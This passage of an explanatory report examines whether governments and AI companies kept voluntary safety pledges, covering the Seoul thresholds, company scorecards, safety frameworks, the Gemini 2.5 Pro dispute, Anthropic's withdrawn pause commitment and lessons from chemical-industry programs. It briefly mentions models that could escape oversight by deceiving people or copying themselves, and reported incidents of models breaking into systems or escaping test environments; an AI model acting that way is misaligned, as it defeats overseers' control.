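The day after companies promised at Seoul to set their own risk thresholds, ministers from 27 countries and the EU announced a plan to identify common ones. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes these as the levels at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Its two main examples are a model that could meaningfully help people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

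In their statement, the ministers planned to work with companies and researchers "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit nine months later. The UK government described the plan in firmer terms. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, went further, saying countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

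The governments that signed the Seoul plan did not set thresholds by the deadline. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets none, nor does the New Delhi declaration or the Paris Call. France and India, which hosted the next two summits, had both signed the Seoul plan.

Some of the reasons were political. French officials had told CSIS in May 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. By the time of the summit, the United States had a new president who wanted faster AI development. RUSI cites a report in The Times that the Americans had insisted on a statement that did not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If so, they did not get everything they wanted, since the environment was one of the final statement's main subjects. Britain complained that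 the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", which include the weapons risks that ministers had named at Seoul.

The task was also difficult. Ministers would have had to decide how much help with a weapon counts as meaningful, how to measure it and what should happen if a model exceeded that level. CFG suggested that governments learn from civil nuclear power and aviation, but those industries had accident records and settled engineering methods, and frontier AI has little of either.

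The ministers expected both the threshold plan and the scientific report before the Paris summit. The report had a chair, a team of writers and a secretariat, and it could describe disagreements without settling them. But the ministers put nobody in charge of the thresholds, and any useful proposal would have had to settle at least some disagreements.

### Funds and coalitions from Paris and New Delhi

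The Paris organizers created new partnerships instead. The French government's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced a coalition of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organizations. France led it with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported that the summit also launched a platform and incubator meant to connect public and private projects and give more people access to AI.

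Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest, also launched at the summit, with $400 million in commitments and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. President Macron's main financial announcement was €109 billion of private investment in French AI, so most of the money announced in Paris was for building AI.

Launching a coalition fulfills only the promise to create it. Judging whether it achieves its purpose would require other evidence, such as whether its members' data centers use less energy for the same work than those of similar companies outside it. The fund is easier to check, since one can compare its payments with the $400 million and look at what the projects produce.

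The promises of wider access to AI made at the New Delhi summit could be valuable to countries that cannot afford large data centers. But nobody tracks what signers do, so a government that had already planned to buy more computers for its universities could count the purchase as compliance. Less than a year has passed since the summit, which is too little time to build much infrastructure.

### Why bodies and reports fared better

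Comparisons like this one favor promises to create a body or publish a report, because a single government can often keep them with its own money and everyone can see whether it has. Shared thresholds require many governments to agree. The Seoul plan asked only for proposals, so it would not have restricted any company by itself, yet it still stalled. The record therefore fits two explanations. Governments may avoid anything that might lead to limits, or they may finish work only when they give someone the staff and responsibility to do it.

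Critics would reply that governments assign staff to the work they want done. A new institute shows voters that something is happening and requires little of AI companies, while a threshold could force a company to give up a product. On this view, the test of GPT-6.2 Astra is an advanced form of theater, because officials examine the model carefully but cannot delay it. The published results fit this view less well. An institute that existed to reassure people would have had little reason to announce, as AISI did, that a model already on sale could, without its safeguards, break into a well-protected network for $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also told organizations to reassess their defenses.

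Defenders can naturally explain the order of events by arguing that governments cannot enforce a limit they cannot measure, and that in 2023 almost none of them could test a frontier model. Chayes and Chayes would call this a lack of capacity, and the institutes have reduced it. Access also grew after the embarrassment of April 2024, as one would expect if a public promise gave officials and journalists something to hold companies to. But better measurement has not yet led to agreement on limits, and the work of a network with "measurement" in its name may go no further than measuring.

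Skeptics can point out that Britain's taskforce, the June 2023 offer of access and the American institute were already under way. They can also explain the later improvement in access without the pledge. Government specialists find weaknesses that a company would otherwise have to find itself, and developers had more reason to want that help as models became better at hacking. The scientific report is harder for skeptics to dismiss, because governments were not producing anything like it before Bletchley, but it did not require any developer to change a model or any government to pass a law.

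## What AI companies did after promising governments

AI companies have mostly kept the promises to governments that they could fulfill by publishing something. All 16 signers of the White House commitments report what their models can do, and twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Outsiders have much less evidence that companies share information with governments or protect their models from theft. The promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous has grown weaker because in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally.

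### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company got a point for each indicator it had met according to its own documents published by the end of 2024, and leaks and news reports did not count.

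The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Scores for single indicators varied even more than scores for companies.

| Kind of promise | Indicator | Companies with a point, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Report what models can do | 16 |
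| Publishing | Report what models should not be used for | 15 |
| Testing | Test for every type of danger the White House listed | 2 |
| Sharing | Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Sharing | Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Sharing | Share information with governments | 2 |
| Securing | Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Stopping | None, since companies first promised this at Seoul | – |

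Companies got no credit for actions they didn't disclose, so the scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that protected its models perfectly but never wrote about it would get the same zero as one that left them unprotected. A company that kept 24 of the 30 promises but documented only 16 would score 53%, the average. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it fair to judge public promises by public evidence, since companies control what they disclose.

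The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-made sound and images, many of them only because they make no models that produce either. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

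Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is decent but not strong. Wang and colleagues partly blamed the wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to keep a promise to work on "advancing privacy".

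A different method gave similar results. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, the companies had made progress on testing and on marking AI-made content, but less on sharing information and on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. The companies were invited to describe their work and had a reason to make it look good, so their low scores in those areas are probably not due only to a failure to disclose what they had done.

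The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already fitted the first group's business better, a selection effect that skeptics would expect. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored 74%, against 41% for other companies. Membership helped them earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point out of 30 explains only a tenth of that gap.

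Nobody had arranged to monitor the companies' commitments. In September 2023 the White House called them "an important bridge to government action", so officials may have expected law to replace them before monitoring mattered. President Trump later revoked the executive order that followed, but nobody canceled the commitments.

### What companies published

The only promise all 16 companies kept was to report what their models can do, which is the promise most like advertising. OpenAI, the top scorer, got no points for reporting its models' limitations or the uses they suit. Skeptics would expect companies to describe a product's strengths more readily than its weaknesses.

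Safety frameworks required more work, but most companies that signed at Seoul wrote one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

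These tests are hard for a young industry, and some of the researchers had helped write the proposal the criteria came from. To get a fairer standard, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | All best practices combined |
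|---|---|---|
| Finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risk and deciding how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in the last row, where companies could most easily copy older industries. Any large bank has a risk officer and internal auditors, yet the median score for a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies got no points for internal audit. Technical uncertainty is a poor excuse for these scores, since appointing a risk officer requires no new science. It is a better excuse for the scores in the second row, where even the combined best practices reach only 39%.

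Stelling and colleagues graded companies on their documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Their results therefore do not show that any company broke a promise. Cohere, for example, scored 8% even though it kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

The wording of most frameworks would also make a broken promise hard to prove. An outsider would have to show that a company's duty to act had begun, what the duty was, and that the company did not carry it out. But many companies define the trigger with unmeasured terms such as "severe" or "acceptable". For serious steps such as pausing development, most use phrases like "may consider". Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through six of the ten steps needed to make a weapon. Without breaking its promise, the company can say that this is not yet severe or, if critics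 prove otherwise, that it considered a pause and decided against it.

Several companies measure a model's risk against that of their competitors' models. If each company accepts a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last one on the market, every release raises the risk that the next company can accept, and the danger could grow while all of them keep their promises.

At Seoul, the companies had agreed to say which risks they would find intolerable, but none of the twelve scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most kept their promise to publish a framework but left out the part that would limit them. Critics can fairly call this decoupling, though defenders can answer that Stelling and colleagues could compare the twelve companies only because they had published something, and that companies can now see which of their competitors' practices to adopt.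 Improvement is not certain, because Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without giving a clear reason.

### Testing and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests covering all the dangers on the White House list. Wang and colleagues also credited only these two with sharing information with a government, because both had signed agreements giving the American safety institute access to their models. All 16 companies had joined the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that they used it to give the government non-public information.

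The best-known accusation of a broken promise concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, without publishing details of its safety tests. About three weeks later it published a short model card, a document that summarizes a model's abilities, limits and test results. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter from 60 British lawmakers of several parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges and wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent".

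Google DeepMind did not answer a journalist who asked whether it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with governments. It later told TIME magazine that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute and to outside testers such as Apollo Research, but that the institute had received it only after the release in March.

PauseAI argued that Google had broken both the letter and the spirit of its commitments. The case on the letter is weaker, because the Seoul text does not require companies to give a government access before release. The complaint about late publication is stronger, because Google had also promised the White House that it would publish reports on its major new models. That promise had no deadline either, and Google could argue that the report was not yet due because it had called the release experimental. A reader of the pledges could still reasonably have expected the test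 results to arrive with the model, since they are most useful to the public before millions of people start using it.

The dispute partly supports the defenders of pledges. The lawmakers had a text to cite, and Google gave an account of its testing that it had not given before. Chayes and Chayes would call this jawboning. But the letter came five months after the release, and Google faced no penalty beyond bad publicity. Google's conduct was also a reversal, which shows that a company that cooperates on one model may not do so on the next. In April 2024 Politico had reported that Google DeepMind had given the British institute access before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet done so.

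US government testing has since grown, but it has become harder to see. On 4 August 2026 the White House went through a framework for evaluating new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, then declined to publish it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy too. The government may have good security reasons for keeping the framework private. But a company that submits its models for every review without saying so would get no credit in a study like that of Wang and colleagues, and the public might never find out if a company skipped one.

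### Protecting models from theft

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points each.

This score is the least reliable measure of what companies did. A company that fully described its defenses would help thieves, and some signers, such as Salesforce, mostly use or adapt models instead of building the most advanced ones. Meta released the weights of its main models at the time, so it had to protect only the weights it had not yet released. All companies with valuable weights also have a commercial reason to guard them. The scores do suggest that many companies could disclose more without increasing the risk of theft, because each of the three measures was documented by at least one company.

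The second-worst average score, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws, and eight companies got no points. Secrecy cannot explain this, because a reward works only if people know about it. A company that said nothing publicly about such rewards had probably not kept its promise, or had kept it so quietly that it was of little use.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

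Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy originally defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety procedures fall behind.

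On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a third version without that commitment. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it said it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote in favor of a more flexible approach than tying the company "to the mast".

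A serious argument lies behind these reasons. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, less careful companies will still build dangerous models. The careful developer will lose the money and staff it needs for safety research, and perhaps its influence over rules for the industry. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

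Critics can reply that the promise was meant for exactly this kind of competition. If all developers had agreed to pause together, nobody would have needed a unilateral commitment. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, so a promise it would keep only while they were behind or equally cautious was weaker than it had seemed. The company could also withdraw the promise without outside approval, just as the pressure to break it was rising.

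Downs and colleagues would have predicted much of this, since they expected deep commitments to fail unless someone punishes cheating. A promise to pause is far deeper than a promise to publish a report because it requires a company to change far more, and the only punishment Anthropic could face for withdrawing its promise to pause was damage to its reputation.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does add a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, rules for outside review of those reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that these measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company has in effect replaced a promise to stop with promises to publish and be reviewed, which companies have found easier to keep. Outside reviewers could still matter a great deal if they are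 free to disagree with the company in public. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34%, the best score in the industry, for the framework it had before this change.

The Seoul text makes the change harder to defend, because its promise to hold back models whose risks stay too high has no exception for when competitors carry on. On a plain reading, Anthropic cannot keep that promise and also reserve the right to continue when its safeguards fall behind.

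But the text also lets signers choose their own thresholds and revise their approaches if they explain the changes publicly, as Anthropic did. A company could decide that a risk is intolerable only if its model adds a lot to the danger from models already on the market, and then keep releasing models for as long as its rivals do. The change goes against the purpose of the Seoul promise without clearly breaking it. Anthropic would clearly break the promise if it released a model after assessing the risk as above its own threshold, and a change of policy does not show that it has done so.

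Fortune reported that four months later, in June 2026, the government effectively withdrew two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by placing them under export controls, and then worked with the company to strengthen security before they became available. Export controls are legally binding, so the episode supports critics who think only binding rules will make a company stop. It also suggests that governments could act with powers they already had, without a new AI treaty or statute.

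### The first deadlines under the White House accord

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 may produce better evidence than the earlier pledges, because auditors can examine things that companies will not publish. President Trump released it under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in mid-October and told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehave. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

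On 3 December the task force and the six signers met and agreed on the first dates. SpaceX now represented its subsidiary xAI. Stan lists five commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment | What would show outsiders that a company kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name and powers of the team's head |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms |
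| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, or an auditor's statement about them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | The committee's members and conclusions |

None of these dates had passed by early December, so the main evidence of compliance was that all six companies had attended the meeting and accepted a timetable. The roadmap is the only item that companies have agreed to announce. The last commitment is weaker than the others because each company only "will aim to" have the committee meet, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors have no deadline for finishing.

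The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. Each company will write its own standards, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually supply common ones. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three were planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027.

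Nobody has settled who is qualified to do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this area of the accord a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from a requirement to use accredited auditors, but the question is fair. Duball reported that President Trump raised a different doubt on the day of the signing, saying it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex.

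Wang and colleagues had proposed that six months after signing a pledge of this kind, each company publicly report what it did about each promise and which of those actions it would not have taken without the pledge. For the White House accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but the signers have not promised one.

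## What voluntary programs changed in other industries

The oldest AI pledges date from 2023, so nobody knows yet whether companies will still keep them in ten years. Corporate pledges on pollution and working conditions go back to the late 1980s, and researchers have compared thousands of signers with companies that did not sign. Most of these programs changed little. The more successful ones usually had outside inspectors, a penalty for members who ignored the rules, or a regulator that could step in.

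### Why a good name attracts free riders

In economics, a club is a group that shares a benefit and can exclude outsiders from it. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied this idea to voluntary environmental programs, whose members share a good reputation. Customers and neighbors cannot see how carefully a company runs its plants, so they take membership as a sign of care. Even members that do nothing to earn this reputation benefit from it.

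Suppose membership is worth $10 million a year to a company and following the rules costs $4 million. A member that complies gains $6 million, while one that ignores the rules gains $10 million unless the club catches and expels it. If the chance of expulsion is *p*, cheating brings in $10 million × (1 − *p*) on average, so complying pays better only when *p* is above 40%. Without inspections *p* is zero, and a company that cared only about money would never comply.

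A club without checks therefore attracts careless companies that want to hide their record (adverse selection), and its members make less effort once they are in (moral hazard). As outsiders notice, the club's good name loses value and careful members have less reason to stay. Demanding entry rules keep careless companies out, but rules that are too expensive to meet leave the club with few members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so no single company has enough reason to prevent that failure.

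Other scholars think members can get one another to comply without formal penalties. Executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, shared codes can change what managers consider normal, and members learn useful techniques from one another at meetings.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry provided a test of these two views. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

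Responsible Care has more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own pollution targets. In the program's first decade, they also graded themselves each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no company for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, and compared members with non-members. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox took emissions data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and judged each plant against others of its size and type.

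Members improved no faster than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members most, by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. Firms that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as club theory predicts, but clean firms showed no sign of leaving.

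The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. An association that reported only its members' progress could have presented this as a success.

In some of King and Lenox's models, members improved more slowly than non-members. This result was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the evidence that the program did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

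The program did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The program may have done better on accidents because companies had more reason to use what they learned about preventing them. An explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbors bear most of the harm from toxic releases.

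### The 33/50 program

Economists have argued for more than 20 years about 33/50, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) program. Starting in 1991, it asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. EPA's *The 33/50 Program* reports a 55% fall by 1995. But the baseline was three years before the program began, so earlier cuts counted toward the goal.

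Innes and Sam (2008) report in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* that the EPA invited 10,167 firms to join a voluntary pollution-reduction program and 1,294 joined. Between 1990 and 1996, participants cut their releases by 59% and other firms by 43%. The 16-point gap would measure the program's effect only if both groups would have made the same percentage cuts without it.

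Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, concluded that joining the program reduced releases. They also found that it lowered firms' current return on investment, which suggests that participants changed their practices. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, attributed the decline in releases to a trend unrelated to the program. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, examined individual plants, some of which had made their own pledges.

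| Study | Sample and period | Comparison group | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical firms, 1991–93 | Firms that did not join | Joining reduced releases | One industry and a short period |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2007) | Firms in 19 industry groups, 1991–95 | Invited firms that did not join | No effect beyond the general trend | Innes and Sam also allowed for trends and found an effect |
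| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturing firms, 1989–95 | Invited firms that did not join | Total cuts equal to more than 45% of participants' 1990 releases | Most of the effect falls in one year, 1992 |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2011) | 2,034 plants of 197 participating firms, 1991–95 | Plants of participating firms that made no pledge of their own | Plant pledges had no link to the decline | Both groups may have cut releases because their parent company had joined |

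A program's estimated effect can also depend on the level at which researchers measure participation. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants cut releases faster, but that the effect looked smaller in firm-level data.

If the program did work, regulators may have been the reason. Innes and Sam found that firms with a recent enforcement action against them were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995 participants' plants were getting an estimated 37% fewer inspections than they otherwise would have. The EPA had said that joining would not reduce inspections, but firms seem to have expected it to. An agency can reward participants this way only if it already has the power to inspect and punish.

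A later program in Ohio also suggests that official attention matters more than joining. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest polluters to set five-year targets. Forty-four joined, along with nine other plants. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) compared emissions from 2003 to 2012 and found that invited plants cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined. Their owners may have expected the state to require cuts if the voluntary ones failed. The study's main weakness is that Ohio chose the plants for their high emissions, and unusually high figures often fall on their own.

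All 53 participants in Ohio contributed to the first annual progress report, but only 42 did so the next year. Elsewhere, early results have sometimes overstated and sometimes understated a program's later benefits. In their survey of the research, Griffiths and colleagues describe a federal climate program whose benefits disappeared after one or two years, and a metal-finishing program whose members pulled ahead only later.

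### Ski resorts, the Global Compact and ISO 14001

The American ski industry's Sustainable Slopes program had no specific environmental standards, outside checks or penalties. Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon's *Is Greener Whiter?* (2004) compared participating and non-participating resorts in the western United States during the program's first years and found that participants had worse environmental grades. However, campaigners had assigned the grades, and the worse resorts may have been more eager to join. Griffiths and colleagues report that Rivera, de Leon and a third researcher later found no difference between the two groups over the first five years.

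The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010 in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015). They found that members did worse than non-members on the more costly and fundamental measures of conduct and improved only on superficial ones. The study's weakness is again selection. Firms with bigger problems may have had more reason to join, though Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for this.

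Expulsion by itself is not enough. The Compact has expelled thousands of companies for failing to submit a progress report, but nobody verifies the reports, so a company can remain a member by writing one every year.

ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organization manages its effects on the environment, requires an outside auditor to certify each participating facility. In 2005 Potoski and Prakash compared certified and uncertified facilities among more than 3,000 regulated under the US Clean Air Act. Certified facilities spent less time in violation of the law. The audits may have deterred deliberate violations, and the management system may have revealed accidental ones. But better-run facilities may also have been more likely to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash used a statistical model to adjust for this, but no such model can fully rule it out as an explanation.

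Audits did less for Responsible Care, which began requiring outside certification in 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. The two results may be compatible, because an auditor who checks a management system can help a plant stay within legal limits without giving it a reason to cut emissions further. Bromley and Powell would call this means-ends decoupling.

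### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors for Western clothing brands had visited factories in the building but had not examined its structure. Within weeks, brands and international unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which more than 200 brands eventually joined.

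Joining was voluntary, but the agreement was legally binding. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and to stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, and a court could enforce the result. The unions brought cases against two brands in 2016. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay more than $2 million, mostly for repairs.

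By 2019, according to the Accord, factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards that engineers found in the first inspections. A rival program run by North American brands reported a similar figure, although it gave unions no right to take a brand to arbitration. Both programs inspected factories and cut off orders to those that refused repairs, so these measures may explain much of the progress. Neither program compared its factories with factories outside both programs.

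In terms of club theory, the Accord made cheating easier to detect and added penalties beyond reputational damage. No AI pledge gives an outside party a similar right to arbitration. Brands may have found the terms easier to accept because the engineers were inspecting their suppliers, whereas an AI company that signed such an agreement would be opening its own laboratories to inspection.

### Which conditions AI pledges meet

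Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that Andrew King drew similar lessons from this research: effective programs have a threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners behind them, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. Weak goals are another common fault. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reports that Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier studies and linked the disappointing results to goals that were too easy.

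| Condition | AI pledges in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside checks | The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors, who will report to each company's board |
| Expulsion or another penalty | None announced in any of the company pledges |
| Credible threat of regulation | Present in part, since the EU has a binding law and the US government put two Anthropic models under export controls in June |
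| Demanding goals | Companies choose their own risk thresholds |
| Proof of good conduct before joining | None required |

The auditors will probably make the White House accord stronger than the early version of Responsible Care. But if they check only whether a company follows its own procedures, they may have little effect on how dangerous its models are, judging by the 2005 change to Responsible Care.

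Frontier AI has very few firms, unlike most of these industries, so statistical comparison is almost impossible. Even with about 1,500 firms, King and Lenox's main model explained less than 7% of the variation in yearly improvement. Chance would have far more influence on a comparison of the accord's six signers with a few outsiders.

However, a small group may be easier to police. American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. There were few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and they faced a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox write that the institute twice gave its assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. There are also few AI developers,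 but they compete intensely, and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government oversight.

Frontier AI also has no measure like pounds of toxic releases. Test scores show what a model can do under certain conditions, not the harm it causes, and the tests change with every generation of models. Averages are also less useful for AI than for pollution. If nine plants in ten cut their pollution, the air is cleaner, but one company that releases a sufficiently dangerous model could outweigh the care of all the others.

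AI companies have begun to disclose some incidents in which models break into outside systems or escape their test environments. These incidents are the closest thing to a common measure, but comparing signers with non-signers would require both to report them by the same rules. The studies of chemical plants could make such a comparison because federal law required every plant above a certain size to report its releases, whether or not its owner had joined a voluntary program.

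## How to tell whether a pledge caused a change

Three AI companies had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and twelve had done so by March 2025. The promise companies made at Seoul may explain the increase, but AI companies also copy one another, and some of the nine newcomers might have published a framework anyway. Researchers have several ways to estimate what those companies would have done without the summit.

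### Why later conduct proves little

Suppose a company pledges in May to test its models for longer, and its average test grows from two weeks to four by the next spring. The pledge may be the reason. But the company may have signed because it had already decided to hire more testers, which is a selection effect. Its tests may have been getting longer every year anyway, as models gained more abilities to check. Or a new law may have required longer tests that same year. In each of these cases, comparing test lengths before and after the pledge would overstate its effect.

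Other errors understate the pledge's effect. The company may have lengthened its tests in April to have something to announce at the ceremony, and anyone who starts measuring in May will miss that change. Researchers call this anticipation. Rivals that did not sign may also have lengthened their tests to keep up, which is called spillover. Comparing the company with those rivals would then hide part of what the pledge achieved.

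### The main methods

A common approach, called difference-in-differences, is to compare signers with non-signers over the same period:

effect = (signers after − signers before) − (non-signers after − non-signers before)

Comparing changes among those who made a pledge with changes among those who didn't assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the pledge. Crediting the EPA's 33/50 program with the 16-point gap between participants and other firms requires the same assumption.

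An event study partly tests that assumption by measuring both groups in each period before and after signing. The simple comparison is misleading if signers were already changing before they signed, as von Stein found with the IMF treaty. A sudden change at the date of signing, or at a deadline, is better evidence, provided nothing else happened at the same time.

When almost every country has joined a treaty, few outsiders remain for comparison. Researchers can instead extend the trend from before the treaty and see whether the real figures depart from it, a method called interrupted time series. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* applied it to global cigarette consumption. The study separated the treaty's effect from that of the policies the treaty recommends, a distinction that also matters for pledges to test AI models.

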